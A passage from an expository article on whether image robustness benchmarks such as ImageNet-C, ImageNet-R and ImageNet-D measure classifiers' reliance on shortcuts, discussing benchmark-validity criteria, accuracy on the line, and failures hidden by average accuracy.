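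That explanation is hard to confirm because ImageNet-D contains only the rare pictures that fooled four networks. Some may be hard because the generator drew an odd-looking object. CLIP's 96% score on the full set of backgrounds suggests that an unusual background alone seldom fools it. ImageNet-D is useful for finding failures that ImageNet-C misses, but its scores don't measure how often networks rely on backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues could have measured that more directly by comparing the same objects on usual and unusual backgrounds before discarding the easy pictures.

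### Three requirements for a shortcut benchmark

Benchmarks made to test for shortcuts also rank training methods differently from one another. They divide images into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and score a method by its accuracy on the group where it does worst. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 training methods. Retraining the last layer was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Across methods, scores on the two were negatively correlated.

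Bell and colleagues propose that a valid benchmark should meet three requirements:

- Ordinary training should fail unevenly, with clearly lower accuracy on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different scores.
- The benchmark should agree with others that test a similar problem, and agree less with those that test a different one.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measured how much of a task's difficulty comes from the shortcut:

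K = log [ P(correct labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / P(correct labels of the worst group | ordinary model) ]

Both models have the same architecture, but the reweighted one was trained with more weight on images from small groups, which makes the shortcut less useful. A high K means discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so the two datasets seem to pose different problems, which helps explain why they rank methods differently. As a check, Bell and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds with city and country backgrounds, and its K was also 1.32.

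ImageNetBG, a background test from the same project as ImageNet-9, met none of the requirements. The standard deviation of an ordinary network's accuracy across ImageNetBG's groups was only 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds. Although it tests backgrounds, researchers can therefore learn little from it about which methods reduce reliance on them.

Bell and colleagues did not assess ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R, but we can apply their requirements to both. Both sets easily meet the second requirement, because the 48 versions of ResNet-50 compared earlier differ widely in accuracy on each.

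ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R meet the first condition only loosely. Ordinary networks do much worse on some corruptions than on others, and much worse on renditions than on photographs. But these groups differ in how hard the images are, whereas Bell and colleagues' groups differ in whether the shortcut gives the right answer, so low accuracy on impulse noise doesn't show that a shortcut failed.

The evidence on the third requirement is mixed. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C̄ rank the 48 networks in nearly the same order, and ImageNet-R agrees better with ImageNet-Sketch than with ImageNet-C. This is good evidence that ImageNet-C measures robustness to corruptions and ImageNet-R measures robustness to renditions. It doesn't show whether either set measures reliance on shortcuts, and nobody can calculate K for them without labels for the shortcut in each image. Labelling the backgrounds in ImageNet-R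 would be a practical start, since researchers could then compare animals in their usual surroundings with animals on blank paper.

### When better models do better on both tests

On many out-of-distribution tests, models with higher accuracy on familiar images also have higher accuracy on unfamiliar ones, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude that benchmarks with this pattern don't include the changes that would make shortcuts harmful. They argue that researchers can therefore often spot an unsuitable benchmark from its scores. Some other researchers take the pattern as a sign that shortcuts do little harm.

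They reason that a shortcut raises accuracy on familiar images, so the models that exploit it most should tend to score highest there. If the shortcut points to the wrong labels in the test set, those models should lose the most accuracy, and accuracy on the test set should no longer rise with accuracy on familiar images. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by the group, specifies that a suitable test must either reverse the shortcut's link to the label or make the shortcut a sufficiently poor predictor of it.

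In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Koyejo gives the example of networks that detect a collapsed lung by looking for the chest tube doctors insert to treat it. X-rays from a new hospital would be unfamiliar in many ways, but if most were taken after treatment, the network could still get the right answer from the tube. It would fail on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the widely used benchmarks they examined still showed accuracy on the line.

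By this argument, ImageNet-C is the more doubtful of our two test sets, because its ranking of the 48 networks follows ordinary ImageNet accuracy more closely. But ImageNet-R's weaker correlation with ordinary accuracy doesn't show that it penalises shortcuts. A suitable test should lack accuracy on the line, but a test can also lack it for other reasons, such as some networks having trained on images that resemble those in the test.

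The argument also depends on which models are compared. Suppose model A scores 80% on familiar images and model B 70%, and a reversed shortcut lowers A's accuracy by 15 points and B's by 10. A still leads 65% to 60%, so accuracy stays on the line even though the better model loses more. The pattern should fail only if some of the models lose ordinary accuracy by avoiding the shortcut, or if A's loss is large enough to outweigh its general advantage.

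Training can also change the pattern while the test set stays the same. In the coloured-digit experiments, the test always weakened the colour shortcut, but whether accuracy stayed on the line depended on how many training labels were wrong. *Accuracy on the wrong line* reports the same effect for satellite images, where stopping training before the models had memorised the wrong labels restored the usual pattern. So a positive correlation is a reason to doubt that a benchmark exposes shortcuts, but it doesn't prove that the benchmark fails to expose them.

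### Failures hidden in an average

A more basic objection is that a cue that keeps working on new data isn't a shortcut. If cows stand on grass nearly everywhere, a model loses little by using the grass to recognize them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reply in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that average accuracy can hide groups of images on which the cue does harm.

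They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the test images for subsets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Across models, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system was 0.86, but it was −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 X-rays. For wildlife photographs from an unfamiliar camera location, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000.

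A search like this could find such subsets by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using one set of models and calculated the correlation using another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the chosen subsets are not just random samples or the hardest images.

Negative correlations still may not be evidence of shortcuts, because wrong labels can also produce them. When a photograph is mislabeled, a better model is more likely to name the object correctly and be marked wrong, while a weaker one may match the label by making the same mistake as the annotator. This matters for ImageNet-C in particular, because it reuses ImageNet's validation labels, including the wrong ones.

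Salaudeen and colleagues did not search ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R. The closest dataset they examined was PACS, with sketches as the test images. The correlation was 0.81 overall, and the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 250 of the 3,929 sketches. Either the better models relied little on shortcuts that mislead them in sketches, or sketches seldom contain the cues that would mislead them. For example, a sketch on blank paper has no grass, so it can't show whether a network would mistake a camel on grass for a cow.
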